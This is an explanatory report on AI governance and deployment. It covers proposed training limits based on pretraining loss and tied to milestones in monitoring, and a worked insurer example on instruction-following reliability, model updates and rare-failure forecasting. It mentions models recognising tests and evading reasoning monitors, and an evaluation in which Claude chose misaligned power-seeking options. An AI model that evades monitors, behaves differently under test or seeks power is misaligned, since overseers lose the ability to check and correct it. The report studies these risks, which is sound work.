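Pachocki proposes a different way to prepare for abilities that nobody can forecast. Developers would agree on a limit, based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and commit not to go past it until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One possible milestone is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. Pachocki expects those monitors to get less reliable as loss falls, and models to get better at recognising tests.

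A developer can forecast a planned model's loss fairly well, so it would know before training whether the model was likely to cross the limit, even if it couldn't tell which abilities would appear past it. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, OpenAI's Sam Altman backed the idea, and METR's Ajeya Cotra called perplexity a natural measure for such limits.

The most immediate objection was that companies' losses aren't comparable, because Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) pointed out that a single limit per token would make Anthropic's models look closer to the limit than they are. OpenAI employees replied that the company hadn't proposed a specific rule and that adjusting for tokens isn't hard. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters does remove the difference, but the companies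 would still have to use the same test text. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily provide that text, although it would have to keep the text out of everyone's training data.

Gaming is harder to rule out. Companies usually want to report a low loss, but under a limit they would want to report a high one. Larsen and colleagues imagine a very capable model that assigns zero probability to every word containing the letter Z. Its loss on ordinary text would be infinite, but it would be almost as useful as it would be without this restriction. Auditors would catch that trick, but they might disagree about subtler cases, such as a company that starts training its models to predict several tokens at once. Davidmanheim replies that a base model's loss is still harder to manipulate than most alternatives.

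Loss can also be misleading when nobody is cheating. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that greater confidence lowers a model's loss only if its accuracy rises to match. Suppose a model choosing between two options is right 80% of the time and always gives its choice a probability of 80%, for a loss of 0.50. A second model is right 85% of the time but always gives its choice a probability of 99%, for a loss of 0.70. A rule that stops models with a loss below 0.60 would stop the first model and allow the second, even though the second is more accurate.

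The limit also wouldn't restrict reinforcement learning. According to the summary in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), Kaplan thinks companies would then put more effort into it, which could be more dangerous than better pretraining. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to estimate how much progress would continue. Among open reasoning models whose base models have the same loss, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 52% as fast as the best open models' scores, with a range of 35% to 75%. If the same holds for closed models, a limit on loss could at most cut the speed of progress roughly in half. Ivanov isn't sure that it does. Companies that could no longer improve pretraining might also move their researchers to post-training and progress faster than this estimate suggests.

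Finally, researchers could keep inventing better training methods while the limit was in force. If methods became three times as efficient each year and the limit lasted two years, a company could apply a ninefold gain in its first training run after the limit ended. A rival that stole the methods or broke the agreement could use them sooner. Larsen and colleagues reply that nearly every way of slowing AI builds up some unused advantage, and that the delay still gives people time to prepare. They would prefer to limit research into better algorithms too, but they support the proposal without that limit, provided a reasonable third party enforces it.

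Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, argued that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to go past the limit. A better measure of loss wouldn't solve this problem. Companies under commercial pressure may decide that they have reached a vague milestone, but they may never reach a strict one, and the agreement could then collapse.

Some critics would rather limit the resources that go into research. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log what they use their chips for and shift many of them to other work. In one example, the share of chips used to make models more capable falls from 66% to 20%. Kaplan wants to combine several measures, including overall ability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

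*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legal speed limits, with a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. A fixed wait gives developers some time to prepare even if every forecast was wrong. But 90 days is less than half the time Anthropic needed for its jailbreak-finding method, so a developer would still have to start work on a similar safeguard before the model existed.

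## How can a user plan around a model that does not exist yet?

An organisation that wants to use a language model for a task can build on today's best model, fine-tune a smaller one, or wait for the next release. A forecast that the next model will score five points higher on a public benchmark isn't enough to choose between these options, because other people chose the benchmark's tasks and wrote its prompts. The organisation needs to know how often a model will get its own task right with its own prompts, and how serious each mistake will be.

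### Five instructions in one job

Suppose an insurer wants a model to answer routine letters. Every reply has to quote the policy number, answer the customer's question, give the correct deadline, promise no payment and stay under 150 words. A reply that breaks any of these instructions is a failure. If the model follows each instruction with probability p and failures are independent, it gets p⁵ of its replies right. (Harada and colleagues found that failures were close to independent when p came from prompts containing all the instructions.)

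The following figures are invented. The insurer answers 10,000 letters a month. A reply costs $6 if an employee writes it and $0.10 if the model does. Checking a reply costs $1.50, and rewriting a bad one costs $6. A bad reply that reaches a customer costs $50 in complaints and corrections.

| Success on each instruction | Replies that meet all five | Monthly cost with checking | Monthly cost without checking |
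|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 86% | $24,500 | $71,600 |
| 99% | 95% | $18,900 | $25,500 |
| 99.3% | 96.5% | $18,100 | $18,300 |
| 99.6% | 98% | $17,200 | $10,900 |

To get 98% of replies right, the insurer needs a model that follows each instruction about 99.6% of the time. Suppose it forecasts that next year's model will reach that rate, and plans to stop checking replies. The saving disappears if the model reaches only 99.3%, and at 99%, going without checks costs $6,600 a month more than keeping them. The best forecasts from small training runs are off by two to four percentage points, and outsiders' forecasts for single tasks are off by far more. The insurer therefore can't use any current method to determine in advance whether it will still need its checkers.

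The choice between building now and waiting is easier. Writing every reply by hand costs $60,000 a month, while today's 97% model with full checking costs $24,500, so each month of waiting costs $35,500. Waiting spares the insurer a later move from one model to another, but if that move costs $30,000, waiting saves money only if the new model arrives within a month. The insurer would lose little by waiting if checking took almost as long as doing the work, as it might for a legal opinion. If a check cost $5, for example, today's model would save only about five cents a reply.

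Tuning a smaller model has to pay for itself before the insurer replaces that model. Each extra percentage point of correct replies saves 100 rewrites a month, or $600. If tuning raised the share from 86% to 92%, a $40,000 project would take 11 months to break even. Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026) report in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* that their company, Verint, has had to replace the models behind its products about once a year.

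Tuned models are also harder to replace. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, examined how open-source projects changed their code after a provider retired a model. Applications that only sent prompts needed a median of six new lines of code, while fine-tuned ones needed nearly 700, although the sample included only 62 fine-tuned applications. An insurer can avoid having a provider retire its model by running an open one on its own computers. But small models may also struggle more with long lists of instructions. In *LIFT* (2026), GPT-5.5's scores declined mildly as researchers added instructions, while those of a weaker "nano" model collapsed.

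### Average and dependable performance

A model can have a high average score and still be very inconsistent. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 136 groups of four very similar questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They ran each question six times on 18 models and used the results to estimate how often a model would be right on a single attempt, and how often it would be right on all 16 attempts if it tried each question in a group four times.

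| Model | One attempt | All 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The five best models scored between 96% and 98% on single attempts but averaged 86% on the stricter measure. On that measure, the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 grew from 6.6 points to 29.4. These figures probably understate how dependable the models are on ordinary easy tasks, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong. Also, almost three quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading images, which matters little to an insurer that handles plain text.

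A model that failed one question was only slightly more likely than usual to fail a similar one, so the insurer can't test one letter about a late payment and assume the model will handle the others. But repeated attempts at the same question tended to succeed or fail together. On average, about half of the shortfall on the strict measure came from questions that a model got wrong all six times.

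This limits what the insurer can gain by letting the model try again. If a program could check all five instructions and repeated failures were independent, one retry would raise the share of correct replies from 86% to 98% without a new model. But if the model gets half of the failed letters wrong every time, retries can't raise that share above 93%.

More reasoning can help too. At its highest reasoning setting, Claude Sonnet 5.5 got all 16 answers right in 68% of groups, compared with 35% at a low setting. A company should therefore test a model at the setting it plans to pay for.

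Human checkers also make mistakes. People working without tools answered 91% of the first questions in the groups correctly. If the insurer's checkers missed one bad reply in ten, today's model would cost about $30,700 a month instead of $24,500, still about half the cost of writing every reply by hand.

Tests that check only results can miss cases where a model doesn't follow an instruction. In *MultiVerse* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use software tools, 30.6% of failed attempts passed every check on the outcome and the final answer but broke an instruction.

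### Sensitivity to wording

Even a model that follows instructions well may fail when someone rewords them. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, used a language model to write nine variants of each of the 541 prompts in IFEval. Some variants rephrased the prompt, some added a harmless extra instruction, and others changed a detail, for example from "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words". GPT-5 passed 95.9% of the original prompts, but only 78.4% when it also had to pass all nine variants of each. When it had to pass just the original and three rephrasings, the figure was 90.4%.

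GPT-5 was the most dependable of the 46 models in that test, but it is now more than a year old, so current models may do better. Even a small model, Qwen3-4B, became more dependable than Llama-3.3-70B, the best open model in the test, when the researchers had it write several answers and filtered out bad ones.

Some of the sensitivity to prompt wording that researchers report comes from how they score answers. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates. Scores varied much less when a language model judged the answers than when a program used rigid matching, which can reject a correct answer because it is worded unexpectedly. Scoring explains less of what Dong and colleagues found, since a 380-word article misses a 400-word minimum however it is worded.

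Larger models aren't always more consistent across prompts. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites an older comparison of Meta's Llama 2 chat models, in which the 70-billion-parameter model had a higher average score than the 7-billion-parameter one. But the larger model's scores varied slightly more between prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.156 against 0.133.

A better prompt can reduce the variation. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) analysed 132,000 prompt variations and found that prompts with higher average scores were less sensitive to rewording. An automatic tool that added technical terms and explicit directions cut the variance by 41%. The insurer can improve its own prompt this way, but it can't control how customers write their letters.

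### Tasks that get worse after an update

A new model with a better average can still get things wrong that its predecessor got right. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) kept the prompts fixed and changed only the model. Each model graded how relevant a passage was to a search query on a scale from 0 to 3, and a grade counted as right only if it matched a human's exactly.

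When GPT-5 mini replaced GPT-4o mini, the share of right judgements on one of two sets of queries fell from 55.8% to 35.6%. Over both sets, 28% of judgements went from right to wrong. With a different prompt, which scored each passage against a list of questions, the same update raised the share from 39.0% to 45.1%, though 11.5% of judgements still went from right to wrong. These changes are large partly because the scoring is strict. Changing a grade from 2 to 3 counts as an error even if people might disagree about it. Small updates caused fewer of these errors, with only 2.3% of judgements going from right to wrong between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash under the first prompt.

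*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) reports similar losses in open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In five updates that all raised average accuracy, each new model failed 10 to 17 of the problems its predecessor had solved on the programming test HumanEval. The predecessors had solved between 43 and 125 problems.

They looked for warning signs of these problems, such as low confidence or a large change in the model's probabilities, but no single sign worked for every task and update. They also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. This clearly helped in only one of three cases, by 1.8 percentage points. In the other two, it lost about as many good answers from the new model as it recovered from the old one, or more.

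An update could raise the insurer's correct replies per 1,000 from 860 to 950 by fixing 110 wrong replies and breaking 20 correct ones. But the 20 new errors might be on letters that the staff no longer check carefully.

A new model may also need a different prompt. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* directs users to a separate guide for each current model. But when Casey's team replaced the model behind a question-answering service, the old prompt worked well with the new one, and neither manual nor automatic rewriting clearly improved the results.

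### Failures too rare for an ordinary test

Some mistakes, such as sending a customer's medical details to someone else, are so serious that even one a month matters. If the insurer tests 500 replies and finds no such mistake, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6% (at 95% confidence), or 60 mistakes a month.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to estimate such risks from a small test:

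1. For each test query, estimate the probability p that the model produces the bad output. This can mean sampling many answers to the same query.
2. Convert p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to estimate the score of the riskiest query among n.

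The line and the probability it implies are:

$$\ln\frac{1}{n}=a\psi_n+b,\qquad -\ln p_n=e^{b/a}\,n^{1/a}$$

Here ψₙ is the score exceeded by one query in n, pₙ is the corresponding probability, and a and b are the fitted constants. Since a is negative, pₙ rises with the number of queries. Suppose that a = −8 and that the riskiest of 1,000 test queries produces the bad output 0.1% of the time:

| Number of queries | Chance that the riskiest one produces the bad output |
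|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 5.4% |

Small risks also add up. If each of 10,000 queries has a one in 10,000 chance of a bad output, the chance of at least one is 63%.

In their main test, Jones and colleagues asked several Claude models how to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. It was too low, the more dangerous kind of error, in 34% of cases.

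In another test, closer to business use, Jones and colleagues wrote 100,000 system prompts that made Claude 3.5 Sonnet an assistant in fields such as sales and medicine. They then asked it multiple-choice questions in which one option was a misaligned action, such as seeking power. Forecasts of the highest probability that it would choose that option were off by an average of 5 percentage points. When no prompt in the small test had made the misaligned option the more likely choice, the error was 14 points.

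A forecast that may be off by a factor of ten can show that a failure is likely enough to need a safeguard, but not how many failures to expect. It also depends on future queries resembling those in the test. The method works only on a finished model, so the insurer would have to repeat it for every new release.

### Preparing for the next model

*AI Assurance* (2026) advises companies to treat a change of model as a full product release. One example is Verint's replacement of Claude 3 Haiku in a service that handles 5.3 million chats a month. Casey's team compared candidates with the old model and ruled out any that they couldn't confidently call more accurate. They also ruled out any that were slower or that returned "I don't know" much more often.

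The team had people grade a sample of answers to check their automatic grader. On the company's own questions, the grader marked about 90% of right answers as correct, but also 38% of wrong ones. After allowing for these errors, the team chose Qwen3-32B as their main replacement. It was cheaper than the old model and answered about ten percentage points more of the company's questions correctly, with a 90% range of 4 to 16 points.

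The insurer could prepare in a similar way, starting before the next model exists:

1. Build a private test set. The insurer could collect 500 real letters, including several wordings of the same request and many that today's model answers correctly. Keeping them private makes it less likely that they end up in a model's training data. Existing tests also save time later. The software company Tursio needed a couple of months for its first change of model, but *Prompt Migration* (2025) reports that a structured process built around a fixed set of tests cut this to a couple of weeks.
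2. Fix the pass mark in advance. To aim for 98% correct replies, the insurer could allow 15 failures in 500. A model with a true success rate of 98% would pass about 95% of the time, and one with a rate of 95% only about 2% of the time. With 100 letters and three permitted failures, the weaker model would pass about a quarter of the time. The insurer should also limit how many letters the new model may get wrong that the old one got right.
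3. Try the new model on limited traffic. It could answer 5% of letters for a month, or about 500, with an employee checking every reply. This would reveal problems with kinds of letter that the test set lacks. The insurer should decide beforehand how many failures will end the trial.
4. Keep a way back to the old model. This means keeping its prompt and settings ready to use, and checking when the provider will shut it down. Providers give between two weeks and a year of notice, and Kim estimates that 82% of the open-source projects' moves away from retired models came after the shutdown date. If the old model has only six weeks left, the insurer can't rely on it throughout a two-month trial, so it needs to start testing replacements as soon as the provider announces the date.
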